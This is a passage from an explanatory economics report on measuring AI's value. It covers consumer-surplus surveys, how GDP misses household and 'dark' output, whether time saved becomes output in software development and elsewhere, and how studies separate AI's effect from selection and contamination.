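Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their limit conservative, which is true if the people who refused $500 meant it. Some may have disliked the idea of selling their access, or not thought hard about a question with no real money at stake. The change in the median is stronger evidence. The median rose from $3.40 to $11.40 in eight months, so the typical user had come to value AI more, though still not very much.

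### Stated and real choices

Nobody in the experiment gave up anything or received a payment, and people often answer differently when real money is at stake. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, avoided this problem. Participants named the most they would pay for a week's subscription to each of four AI assistants, and the researchers then picked one assistant at random. Anyone whose bid at least matched the cost of providing it got the subscription at that cost, and lower bidders got nothing. Because the bid determined whether participants bought the subscription but not the price, they had no reason to misstate what it was worth to them. Doing the same for giving up AI would be harder, because researchers would have to check that people stayed away from every AI tool for a month.

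*What AI is actually worth*, a blog post by stevenc81, argues that the true surplus is closer to $25 billion. One reason is that, on average across many goods, people demand about seven times as much to give something up as they would pay to get it. Dividing $124.50 by seven gives about $18 a month, or $25 billion a year. The ratio may not hold for chatbots. But standard theory predicts only a small gap when the sums are small relative to income, so a large gap would be a reason to distrust the answers.

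Another objection in the same post is that 94% of ChatGPT's weekly users decline to pay $20 a month for something supposedly worth $124.50. This objection is weaker, because those users can still use the free version. Declining to pay shows that the paid version isn't worth $20 a month more to them than the free one, not that AI as a whole is worth less than $20.

Card records are a better measure of what people pay. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) used the card transactions of 174 million US consumers and found that 2.9% of them were paying for at least one of the four largest AI services in April 2026. Nearly all had plans costing $30 a month or less. In the survey, 25.5% of AI users had a paid subscription, or about 14% of working-age adults. The survey includes smaller vendors and subscriptions that employers pay for, which explains some of the gap.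 The rest suggests that people who answer online surveys use AI more heavily than most. The median value for regular users was $37 a month higher than for infrequent users, so having even slightly too many regular users in the survey would raise the total.

Egan and colleagues also found that people switch easily between AI services and are sensitive to price. They conclude that vendors will struggle to raise prices and that consumers will probably keep a large share of the surplus. Their findings support the direction of the Stanford estimate, but not its size.

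#### Overlap with gains at work

Almost half of the people in the March 2026 survey used AI for their jobs, so giving it up for a month would also mean losing it at work. An accountant who refuses $200 to give up AI for a month because it saves her ten hours is valuing the same hours that other researchers count when they ask workers how much time they save. If her employer uses those hours to increase sales, their value is also counted in GDP.

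Adding the $183 billion to GDP would therefore count some gains twice. The survey does capture one gain that the output figures miss, which is when workers use the time they save to work at an easier pace. But the data don't show how much of the total comes from work. Using AI for a job is associated with a median value about $9 a month higher, after controlling for frequency of use and other differences.

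The estimate may also be too low, because people may forget the AI inside search engines and other products, and because losing AI for a year could be worse for them than losing it for 12 separate months. But the estimate leaves out any harm, such as lost skills or compulsive use.

#### Surplus compared with revenue

According to Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), Collis and Brynjolfsson wrote in the Wall Street Journal that Americans got $97 billion of surplus from generative AI in 2024, while OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google earned about $7 billion from it in the United States. For 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare a surplus of $172 billion with worldwide revenue of $14.2 billion. The revenue figure is the research firm Gartner's July 2025 forecast for that year, and sales have grown quickly since.

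OpenAI's revenue was running at about $25 billion a year in early 2026 and Anthropic's at $30 billion, according to stevenc81. Egan and colleagues report that consumers provide about 60% of OpenAI's revenue and 20% of Anthropic's, so the two companies earn about $21 billion a year from consumers worldwide. The surplus of US users is about eight times that amount, but it would be smaller than that amount if every user valued AI at the median.

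The blog post concludes the opposite, that vendors already capture more than consumers do. It compares its $25 billion for consumers with $80 billion to $100 billion of US revenue. Most of that revenue comes from businesses, so a fair comparison would also have to include what businesses gain from AI, which nobody has measured well.

### What people do with AI at home

Much of the use that GDP misses takes place at home. OpenAI has reported that 69% of messages in the consumer version of ChatGPT were unrelated to work (cited in Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026). Their paper, *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, studied the browsing records of more than 200,000 US households between 2021 and 2024.

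Households that adopt ChatGPT may differ from others, or may start using it because of a change in their lives, such as a job search. To account for this, the researchers estimated how much of each household's web browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, a chatbot could have helped with. They used that estimate to predict which households would adopt ChatGPT, then compared how browsing changed in households with higher and lower predicted adoption.

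ChatGPT raised the time that households spent on leisure sites about four and a half times but left the time they spent on productive tasks, such as studying or looking for information, unchanged. Because people mostly used ChatGPT during productive tasks, Blank and colleagues infer that these tasks became 76% to 176% more efficient and that households spent the time they saved on leisure.

That inference relies on a model, because the records measure time spent, not what people got done. The researchers used rainfall, which affects how long people spend online, to estimate how each kind of browsing normally changes with total time online. Time on productive tasks didn't fall, so the extra leisure time online must have come from somewhere the data don't cover. The records include only home computers, so some of it could have moved from phones.

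None of this would enter GDP even if the estimate were exact, because the accounts leave out most unpaid work that people do for themselves. The UK's statistics office has put the value of such household production at about 63% of measured GDP.

### Work that disappears from the accounts

*AI Dark Output*, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis in May 2026, uses the term *dark output* for AI work that national accounts miss or distort. It includes both work that people used to do and AI now does, and new work that nobody did before because it cost too much. When the cost of a literature review falls from $2,000 to $2, for example, people start doing one before every project. SemiAnalysis expects this new work to become the larger part in the long run.

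Economic statistics can miss or misplace the value of work done with AI in four ways. The work may move from a seller into the buyer's own firm or home, its price may collapse, its value may be recorded in the wrong industry, or the work may be new and never have had a price. These cases have very different effects on GDP.

When a firm replaces a $10,000 human resources service with $10 of AI, GDP is unchanged at first, although SemiAnalysis, which gives this example, concludes that it falls by $9,990. A business's purchase of the service counts as an intermediate input, so the firm's value added rises by $9,990. The old supplier's value added falls by $10,000 and the AI vendor's rises by $10, which brings the total change to zero. GDP can then rise if the people who provided the service find other work.

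The argument is correct when the buyer is a household. If 1,000 clients of the tax firm prepared their own returns with a $20 subscription each, household spending would fall from $300,000 to $20,000. GDP would fall by $280,000 until the firm's staff found other work, even though the same 1,000 households would have filed their returns. Each client would be better off by $280, less the value of their time.

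| What happens | Example | Effect on GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Work moves inside a firm | The firm replaces a $10,000 service with $10 of AI | No direct change |
| Work moves into a home | A family does its own taxes with a chatbot | Falls |
| The price of something households buy collapses | A $150 will costs $0.50 | Falls, unless the price index records the drop |
| Value appears in the wrong industry | A hospital's paperwork gets faster, but only the AI vendor's sales show it | No change in the total |
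| A firm does new work that nobody would have paid for | Staff get a short briefing before each meeting | Rises only if the firm sells more or cuts its costs |
| A household does new work that nobody would have paid for | A chatbot plans a family's holiday | No change, apart from any fee |

Much dark output is therefore a problem for industry figures but not for the national total. A firm's new work also differs from a household's, because it is hard to say what a thousand extra briefings are worth if they never help the firm sell more, serve customers better or spend less.

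### Why a will is hard to count

Price collapses matter most in services, because statisticians rarely count services directly. A screw factory can report how many screws it made, but legal advice has no standard unit, so statisticians estimate how much work a law firm did by dividing what its clients paid by a price index. Coyle and Poquiz raise the same difficulty with an AI-generated song, whose unit could be its length, its complexity or something else.

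SemiAnalysis uses the example of a simple will, which fell in price from $400 to $150 over 30 years, or about 3% a year. A price index that missed this decline would have been off by only a little each year. If a chatbot then writes the same will for $0.50, the price falls by more than 99% almost at once.

Consider a town whose lawyers write 80 simple wills at $150 and 20 complicated ones at $1,000, for $32,000 in all. If AI takes over the simple wills, the lawyers are left with $20,000 of work and the AI vendor earns $40. The town still gets 100 wills, so its real output of wills is the same. But if the price index tracks only what lawyers charge for the same jobs, statisticians will record a fall in real output of about 37%.

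The average price of a lawyer's will has risen from $320 to $1,000, although no lawyer has raised a fee. A cruder index that treated this rise as inflation would do worse, showing the lawyers' real output falling by 80%. The US producer price index guards against this error by aiming to follow the same service over time. That doesn't help when the service moves to a supplier in another industry, unless statisticians decide that the chatbot's will and the lawyer's are the same product.

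#### What the $1.5 trillion is

SemiAnalysis's most prominent figure is $1.5 trillion, or about 5% of US GDP. This is the labour cost of tasks that current AI could substantially speed up or take over. As the firm states, it measures exposure to AI, not output missing from GDP.

SemiAnalysis decides which tasks to count by ranking evidence on six levels, from benchmark results up to an insurer agreeing to cover AI's mistakes. The $1.5 trillion covers tasks with evidence at the fourth level or higher, which usually means a business has said it uses AI for them in its normal operations. SemiAnalysis had found no cases at the fifth level, where AI's work is successfully defended in court, or at the sixth, where an insurer backs it. Most of its evidence pointed to AI helping workers rather than replacing them.

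The firm sells detailed data on dark output to subscribers, so it gains if people worry about what the official figures miss. The estimate uses only paid jobs and leaves out household work. Nobody has yet published a figure for how much output has actually gone dark.

### The earlier debate about the internet

Economists had a similar debate a decade ago. US labour productivity growth had slowed sharply after 2004, just as smartphones, free search and social networks were spreading, and some economists thought the statistics were missing the benefits.

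Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, agreed that the statistics missed a lot, but they always had. Video recorders and mobile phones, for example, entered the consumer price index about a decade after they went on sale, when their prices had fallen by around 80%. Mismeasurement could explain a slowdown only if it had become worse, and the paper found no sign of that. Correcting the prices of computers, communications equipment and software raised estimated productivity growth more before 2004 than after, so the slowdown looked slightly larger.

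They also argued that most of the benefit of free online services doesn't belong in GDP. People combine an internet connection with their own time to produce something they enjoy, just as they do when they buy a football and play with their children. GDP includes the price of the ball but not the value of the time spent playing. They still compared the gain from free services, worth about 0.3% of GDP a year, with the slowdown of about 1.75 percentage points.

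Chad Syverson, a University of Chicago economist, calculated in a 2016 working paper that the United States would have been producing at least $2.7 trillion more a year without its productivity slowdown. In the published version, *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017), he used four tests to examine whether uncounted benefits could plausibly be that large.

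- Productivity growth slowed in 29 of 30 countries with data, and it slowed no more in those where computing and the internet mattered most.
- The largest estimate of the internet's surplus, which values every hour of leisure at the average wage, came to $842 billion, less than a third of the missing output.
- To make up the difference, the real value added of the computer and information industries would have had to grow by six times as much as the statistics recorded.
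- Recorded national income had run ahead of recorded output, as it might if firms were paying workers to make things they gave away. But that gap opened in 1998, before the slowdown, and came from high profits and not from wages.

Syverson's main point was that only growth in the surplus counts. Consumers already had plenty of uncounted surplus in 2004, so the relevant figure is how much it had grown by 2015. In a 2018 interview quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Syverson on Productivity* (2018), he put the missing output at about $4 trillion, or $12,000 a person.

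#### Applying the same tests to AI

By this reasoning, the relevant figure is the $67 billion by which AI surplus grew in the year to July 2026, not its $183 billion total. That growth is about 0.2% of GDP, even with the high answers included. It is similar to the 0.3% a year that Byrne and colleagues estimated for free online services, a gain that GDP was already leaving out. The AI gain would therefore add to the true growth rate only if it came on top of older uncounted gains rather than replacing them, as when people ask a chatbot instead of a search engine.

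To add one point a year to growth, dark output would need to increase by about $300 billion every year. At that rate, all $1.5 trillion of exposed labour would have to disappear from the accounts within five years, with none of the work still counted in firms' sales or profits.

The older estimates of consumer surplus may have been too low. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, points to later studies that found large gains to households from online shopping and fast home internet. But the surplus would have to be more than three times Syverson's largest estimate to account for the productivity slowdown.

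### Why AI might be different

The strongest reply comes from Korinek and McKelvey, who argue that people's limited time capped how much value free websites could add, and that this cap weakens if AI can replace workers.

If so, a household could get a will, a tax return and a term of tutoring for a few minutes of its own time. The amount of work leaving the market would no longer depend on how many hours people were willing to spend doing it themselves. Byrne and colleagues' comparison with playing football would fit less well, because the household would be receiving a service it used to buy rather than producing one with its own labour. Tax software had already moved some of this work out of the market by 2016, but people still had to fill in the forms.

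A weakness in the reply is that an AI that can replace a lawyer frees the lawyer to do other paid work, which counts in GDP. Output would stay hidden from GDP on a large scale only if the people AI replaced could not find comparable jobs, or if AI took over most of what households buy. In the first case, the problem would appear in employment data long before anyone agreed on how to measure the value of wills. The evidence so far, including SemiAnalysis's own, doesn't show replacement on that scale.

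Gains that GDP leaves out also don't raise tax revenue, as Byrne and colleagues noted. A family that writes its own will for $0.50 is better off, but the government collects less tax from the lawyer it would have hired.

Household data would show whether work is moving out of the market. Brookings proposes accounts that would identify AI services separately and record how households use their time. Statisticians could then check whether families that spend less on lawyers and tax preparers are going without those services or getting the work done at home.

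## Does time saved become output?

A saved hour adds to output only if the worker spends it on something useful, the people who handle the next step can keep up, and somebody wants the result. Forecasts based on time savings usually assume all three conditions hold. Several groups of researchers have now studied whether saved time becomes output, most closely in software development, where computers log almost every step of the work.

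### Checking and extra chores

AI creates some work that even careful workers' estimates of time saved can miss, though they subtract the time spent checking its output. The tax firm, for example, has to decide which client records its staff may paste into a chatbot. Workers also can't subtract chores that AI creates for their colleagues.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024 across 11 occupations chosen because chatbots should help most in them, including accountants, teachers, office clerks and software developers. Even where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 12% of users said the tools had brought them extra work. Where employers did promote them, about 18% of users had taken on entirely new tasks.

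About 42% of the new AI tasks involved producing something, such as a first draft of an advertisement. Another 35% involved checking AI's output or making sure people used it properly, and 26% involved fitting the tools into the firm's routines. Some of the extra work fell on people who had never used a chatbot. One in ten teachers in this group reported new tasks, mostly because their students were using AI. The survey counted people rather than hours, so it can't show how much of the saved time the new tasks took.

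### Where workers put the time

Humlum and Vestergaard also asked users what they did with the time they saved. About 85% moved on to other tasks, about 30% spent longer on the task they had just sped up, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure time.

In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 Korean workers for the Bank of Korea in mid-2025. People who had used generative AI in the previous week said it had cut their working time by 3.8% on average. About half of them had saved almost nothing, while a small group had saved more than 20%. Across all workers the saving was 1.4%, the same as in the US survey of November 2024.

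Suh and Oh also asked workers how much they produced, counting their output before AI as 100. Workers who saved more time did not report producing more. The correlation between time saved and reported output was 0.008, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The share of work time that users spent on leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points, and Suh and Oh conclude that workers took the gain mainly as leisure on the job.

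Their figures support a weaker conclusion. An increase of 1.3 points accounts for only about a third of a 3.8% saving. Output could also have risen despite a correlation near zero, since every user could have produced 5% more however much time they saved. People's guesses about time saved and output are also rough, which pushes the correlation towards zero even if the two are linked. More than a third of users said their output had fallen, and some of them may have misread the question.

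Danish workers may have been reluctant to admit to longer breaks because the national statistics office had invited them to the survey, so the true Danish result may be closer to the Korean one. Among Korean users whose output had changed by the same amount, those who saved more time were more satisfied with their jobs.

### Pay and hours in Denmark

If chatbots helped the tax firm sell more returns, some of the extra money might reach its staff. Humlum and Vestergaard looked for such an effect by linking the survey answers to official monthly records of pay and hours up to December 2024. They compared chatbot users with similar non-users, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

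Earnings and recorded hours followed the same trend in both groups. The estimates rule out an average effect of more than 2%. The result held for daily users, for people who reported large gains and in each of the 11 occupations. Hiring and layoffs were no different at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. By the end of 2024, then, Danish employers had not used the time saved to cut paid hours.

The March 2026 paper is a new version of Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), which estimated an average time saving of 3%, far below the savings in the early experiments. Humlum told Fortune (2025) that most of those experiments had studied the occupations where AI saves the most time. According to Futurism, the 2025 version also estimated that only 3% to 7% of the productivity gains reached workers' pay.

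A 7% share of a 3% gain is only 0.2%, or about $125 a year on a salary of $60,000, which is too little for the comparison to detect. A 3% rise in pay would have been visible in the Danish records, so users did not receive the whole gain. The records can't show whether firms gained, because Humlum and Vestergaard had company accounts only up to 2022.

Chatbot users were more likely to have moved to a new occupation, often in IT support or office work, and the earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers'. But too few users moved to raise average earnings. Humlum and Vestergaard report in a summary of *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* that 98% of users saw no effect on their earnings.

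### When only one stage speeds up

A worker can speed up some tasks alone, such as answering email, but others, such as meetings, can only be shortened if colleagues agree. In a study by Dillon and colleagues, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI and time allocation* (2025), workers who used a new AI tool spent three fewer hours a week on email, a cut of 25%, while their time in meetings did not change significantly.

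Suppose each of the tax firm's returns takes two hours to draft and two more for a senior accountant to check and discuss with the client. Fifty people draft, fifty check, and together they finish 1,000 returns a week. AI then makes drafting ten times as fast, cutting it to 12 minutes per return.

If everyone keeps the same job, the firm saves 1,800 hours of drafting a week but still finishes and sells only 1,000 returns. The drafters could produce 10,000, but their colleagues can check only 1,000.

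To gain from the faster drafting, the firm has to move people from drafting to checking. Each return now takes 2.2 hours, so the firm's 4,000 weekly hours are enough for about 1,800 returns, with 9 people drafting and 91 checking. Drafting is ten times as fast, but output has not quite doubled. Drafting a hundred times as fast would add only about 160 more returns, and even instant drafting could not take the firm past 2,000. In general:

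output after ÷ output before = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ β)

Here s is the share of working time that the faster stage used to take, and β is how many times faster it has become. As β grows, the result approaches 1 ÷ (1 − s).

Economists call the slow stages *weak links*. Jones and Tonetti apply the idea to whole economies in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, summarise the argument that when tasks depend on one another, the weakest link holds back total production, so automating the other tasks has only a limited effect. In a related paper, Jones calculates that output can rise by at most a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − s), where s is the share of spending that goes to the automated tasks. Software is about 4% of GDP, so by this formula even free and instant software would raise output by only about 4%. The formula leaves out any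 changes that cheap software would make possible in other industries.

### Six stages of making software

Demirer and colleagues tested the weak-link argument on more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Developers write lines of code in files, save related changes together as a *commit*, and submit a *pull request* to ask colleagues to review the changes and add them to the project. From time to time, they publish a finished version of the software, called a *release*.

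The researchers studied three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; supervised agents, which edit files while the developer watches; and autonomous agents, which work on a task alone and submit a pull request. They used Microsoft's internal records and public traces, such as a Claude Code settings file, to determine when each developer started using a tool. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, since a developer from the same week might have been using AI privately.

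The table gives the increase in each developer's weekly activity 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The researchers add the three effects to get a cumulative figure.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | about 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | about 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | about 180% |
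| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | about 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not estimated | about 30% |

The two most quoted figures, 180% more commits and 30% more releases, cover slightly different sets of tools. Autonomous agents can't publish a release by themselves, so the researchers did not estimate their effect on releases. Without those agents, commits rose by about 145%, so most of the gap between commits and releases remains.

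The release figure is also the least certain. The researchers could calculate it only for the minority of developers who had published a release shortly before adopting AI. The 20% gain from supervised agents came mainly from Claude Code users, whose releases rose by 29%. Users of the other two tools published hardly any more releases than before.

The percentages are averages across developers, so going from one commit a week to two counts as a 100% gain. With supervised agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. Total code therefore grew by less than the averages suggest. Some of the gain may also reflect people trying new tools when they are busy, since developers who adopted Docker, a tool without AI, made 23% more commits.

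Demirer and colleagues fitted a model of the six stages to the autocomplete results, because autocomplete helps only with writing code. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the work arriving from one stage and the human effort at the next, so more of one does little to make up for less of the other. In the fitted model, the extra code from autocomplete raises releases by about 9%, and even an unlimited supply of code would raise them by less than 10%.

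### A company that doubled its code changes

The GitHub data show where the gain shrinks but not what happens inside a firm. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies one mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' productivity within a year. The target was the number of merged pull requests per engineer, meaning those accepted into the company's code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

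The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. A stricter analysis compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over those months. By this measure, AI multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once in early 2026, so the data can't show whether AI caused it. Two other statistical methods gave gains of only 14% and 18%, and the 18% gain was not statistically significant.

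The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests developers didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. They also worked only about one more day a month. New features per developer roughly doubled, while bug fixes rose 2.6 times. The researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or ones that AI had introduced.

The company had the same problem as the tax firm's senior accountants. Pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company responded mainly by relying more on AI tools, which reviewed 19% of pull requests before the change and 84% after it. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%.

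Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But reversals reflect only the faults someone has found, and reviewers who read less will find fewer. Reversals per developer also rose by about 40%, though the number of pull requests rose faster.

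This company had unusually favourable conditions. It did not limit developers' spending on AI, and by April 2026 the average developer used $856 of Claude Code a month, nearly 29 times what the tax firm pays per person. The gain was 44% in code projects started since 2022, but only 12% in older ones, too small to distinguish from zero. The company also counted pull requests, which come two stages before releases in the GitHub data. The study had no measure of what customers received, so the doubling could have produced a much smaller increase in finished software.

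### Output that nobody wants

Finished software also needs users. Demirer and colleagues tracked new apps in four online stores up to spring 2026. Apple's App Store had about 30,000 to 50,000 releases a month from 2023 to early 2025, and roughly 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. Releases in Google's app store recovered modestly after a long decline, and SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, had no increase in releases.

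The extra apps did not bring extra use. The researchers added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months, and the totals were flat or falling in the three large stores. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The new apps may be worse, or people may have no more time to look for apps than before.

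The app data provide little information about most commercial software, because companies rarely sell their internal systems through an app store. Ratings are also a poor guide to value, since an app that saves one small business an hour a day may have a single user who never rates it.

The same problem affects work inside firms, where there are no download counts. Suppose a manager asks a chatbot for a market report that would take an analyst a week, and gets it in ten minutes. By the method that researchers use on chat records, AI has saved nearly 40 hours. But the manager would never have paid for a week's work and may value the report at only half an hour of it. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) calls jobs like this "Cadillac tasks", new tasks where the speed-up is far larger than the gain in value.

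### Gains that go to customers

Even when the extra output sells, the firm that produced it may not keep the gain. Rival tax firms can buy the same chatbot, so they will cut prices to compete for clients, and most of the benefit will go to the clients.

Lower prices also spread the bottleneck from one firm to the whole economy. Suppose households spend half their money on things that AI makes ten times cheaper and half on things it doesn't affect, such as haircuts, and keep buying the two in the same proportions. They can buy about 1.8 times as much as before, but the cheaper things now account for 9% of their spending. Another tenfold price cut would let them buy only 9% more.

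Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, list continued high spending on whatever AI automates as one of five conditions for growth above 10% a year. Firms would also have to automate work quickly across the whole economy, find buyers for the output, avoid destructive cyberattacks and speed up research enormously. Moll and Imas think it extremely unlikely that all five will hold in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4% to 5% a year a more reasonable baseline, still more than double the current rate.

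### The case for larger gains

The weak-link argument depends on the slow stage staying slow. Firms have a strong incentive to speed it up, and the company that He and colleagues studied did so within months by automating much of its code review. Developers' output also rose by about 12% when they started using AI and grew further with practice, and most of that later increase accompanied heavier use. Bontadini and colleagues expect a similar delay across the economy, because firms have to redesign jobs and processes before they can benefit from AI. Factories needed a comparable reorganisation to benefit from electric motors.

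Newer tools also help at later stages. Autonomous agents raised pull requests by more than twice as much as commits, because they write the pull requests themselves. Supervised agents produced larger gains than the model fitted to autocomplete predicted at every stage between writing code and publishing it. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the gain rose sharply after Anthropic released the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, thinks developers probably gained more speed from AI in early 2026 than a year before. The Danish data end in 2024, before any of these agents were in wide use.

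Saved time can also go into things a firm would not otherwise have made. At the company He and colleagues studied, managers who had written little code started contributing again, and their output rose by 86% when they adopted AI. Demirer and colleagues followed each app for only three months, but a new product may take years to find customers. That delay is a good reason to expect more output later, though a firm could give the same explanation for a product that never sells.

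Time savings may understate the gain when AI improves the work itself. A tax preparer who uses a chatbot to find a missed deduction may save no time and still produce a better return. Counting releases can also understate the gain, because 30% more releases could contain far more than 30% more features. Many Danish users reported better quality and more creativity, especially where employers encouraged chatbot use. The Marginal Revolution post describes the opposite experience, in which many research tasks went faster but the final product did not improve.

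Both are people's judgements of their own work. The company records that He and colleagues studied are harder evidence, and they show neither a sudden drop in quality nor a clear improvement.

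## Can a gain be credited to AI?

Suppose the tax firm's staff start using AI in January and prepare 3% more returns that year. To tell how much of the increase came from AI, the owner would need to know how many returns the same people would have prepared without it. Nobody can observe that, so researchers estimate it, usually from similar firms or workers without AI. The difference between the two groups is the effect of AI only if both would otherwise have done equally well, and often they wouldn't have.

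### Adopters were already different

Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, linked the customers of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large employers, to the accounts of US public companies. In 2024 the median adopter had revenue of $2.3 billion, compared with $210 million for the median company without an account. Adopters tended to have higher revenue per employee before they bought the product. By 2021, before ChatGPT existed, they had invested more per worker in research, software and organisation.

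The heaviest users also had the highest revenue per employee, which a reader could easily mistake for an effect of using AI. Chatterji and colleagues, who all work for OpenAI or were paid contractors on the study, warn against reading the adoption figures as evidence of cause and effect.

Suppose firms that adopt AI grow by 5% in a year and other firms by 2%, a gap of 3 points. Before anyone had AI, the future adopters were growing by 4% and the others by 2%, so 2 points of the gap were already there:

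effect of AI = gap after adoption − gap before adoption = 3 − 2 = 1 point

For a firm with $12 million of value added, like the tax firm, crediting the whole gap to AI would make a gain of $120,000 look like one of $360,000.

The subtraction assumes that the adopters' 2-point lead would have continued without AI. AI's effect was 2 points if the lead would otherwise have shrunk to 1 point, and zero if it would have widened to 3. A shrinking lead is plausible when firms buy new tools after an unusually good year, because such years rarely repeat.

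Selection can also make AI look worse than it is. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) reports that large companies that have gone further with AI don't consistently have higher revenue per employee. One possible reason is that, outside the technology sector, firms with less productive staff find AI more attractive. The same thing can happen among workers. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that customer-service agents at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba used an AI assistant more if they had lower ratings. A simple comparison of users with non-users there could have made a helpful tool look harmful.

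### What comes with the tool, and who else has it

Firms rarely buy AI and change nothing else. If the tax firm also replaces its old software, trains its staff and hires a new office manager, anyone who simply compares this year's productivity with last year's will credit AI with the effects of those changes too.

In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), 66 large firms gave Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for email, documents and meetings, to randomly chosen workers. Workers opened it in 6% of weeks on average at the firm that used it least, and in 75% at the firm that used it most. A worker's firm explained 26% of the differences in use between workers, while the worker's own earlier habits explained only 12%.

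Dillon and colleagues, most of whom work for Microsoft, could not observe the reason but suggest training and management as explanations. A firm that trains its staff well in AI probably trains them well in other things too. Good management could then lead to both heavy use of AI and good results.

Comparison groups also tend to use AI themselves. Some of the workers who were meant to go without Copilot got a licence anyway, and anyone could open ChatGPT in a browser. A company without a ChatGPT Enterprise account may have bought a rival product. Barr (2026), in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, a speech by a Federal Reserve governor, mentions evidence that some workers use AI without their managers' knowledge. Such *contamination* makes a useful tool look weaker:

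measured gap ≈ effect of using AI × (share of the AI group who use it − share of the comparison group who use it)

If AI makes people 10% faster, and 80% of the AI group and 30% of the comparison group use it, the measured gap is only 5%. A researcher who knows both shares can divide the gap by the difference between them to recover the 10%, as long as AI helps everyone about equally. If some people in the comparison group hide their AI use, this correction will be too small. Comparison groups are also getting harder to find, since 78% of the firms in the executive survey of summer 2026 already used AI.

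### Rivals' losses and changing tools

Suppose a town has 100 identical tax firms, each with 50,000 clients, and researchers give AI to half of them at random. The firms with AI answer questions faster, and each wins 1,000 clients from a firm without it. The AI group now has 51,000 clients per firm and the comparison group 49,000, so the researchers measure a gain of 4%. But each firm with AI has grown by only 2%, and the town's firms together prepare as many returns as before.

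Economists call this *business stealing*. It isn't caused by selection, because the firms were identical and some were given the tool at random. The opposite error can also happen if firms without AI copy better ways of working from those with it, since the gap between them then shrinks even though the whole town has gained.

The tool can also change before the researchers have finished. Alibaba's trial lasted four weeks in January and February 2024, but the paper reporting it is dated November 2026, so the results may describe a tool that no longer exists. Dillon and colleagues collected data from September 2023 to October 2024, the first year of a product that Microsoft was still developing, so their averages cover several versions of it.

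### Random assignment

Assigning the tool by coin toss removes selection bias, because who gets it no longer depends on who is good at the job. Apart from the tool, the groups then differ only by chance, and chance differences shrink as the groups grow. The comparison can still be wrong if giving the tool to one participant affects another's results, as it does when participants compete for clients or share logins.

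Alibaba randomly gave 2,895 of 5,940 customer-service agents an assistant that suggested what a customer's problem was and how to solve it. Ni and colleagues, two of whom work for Alibaba, found that agents with the assistant identified the problem 7.9% faster and finished chats 1.1% sooner, which is about 5 seconds of an average chat of about 466 seconds. Customers gave slightly higher ratings, but they were just as likely to return with the same problem within three days.

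These figures measure the effect of having access to the assistant. On an average day, agents with access used its suggestions in 29% of their chats. To estimate the effect of using it, Ni and colleagues assumed that access changes nothing when an agent ignores the assistant. They checked this on agents who never used theirs and found no significant change in their results. They estimated that using it cut the time to identify a problem by 27.6% and the length of a chat by 4.1%. The effect of use is closer to what the tool can do, but the effect of access is the better guide for a firm deciding whether to buy it, because some staff will ignore the tool.

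The average also hid some losses. For the fifth of agents with the best earlier ratings, customers became less satisfied and came back more often. These agents handled several chats at once, and they spent longer away from each chat when they used the assistant.

The trial can't show whether Alibaba used the 5 seconds to serve more customers, or whether better service took sales from rivals. All the agents had been in the job for less than a year. To extend the result to the whole economy, a researcher has to make assumptions about every other kind of work, and about what happens to prices and jobs once every firm has the tool.

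### Staggered rollout

Firms adopt AI at different times, so researchers can compare them even when adoption isn't randomized. They measure how a firm's growth changes after it adopts AI and subtract the change over the same months at similar firms that haven't adopted it. This assumes that without AI, growth would have changed by the same amount in both groups. Researchers can check whether growth moved in parallel before adoption, but not whether it would have continued to do so without AI.

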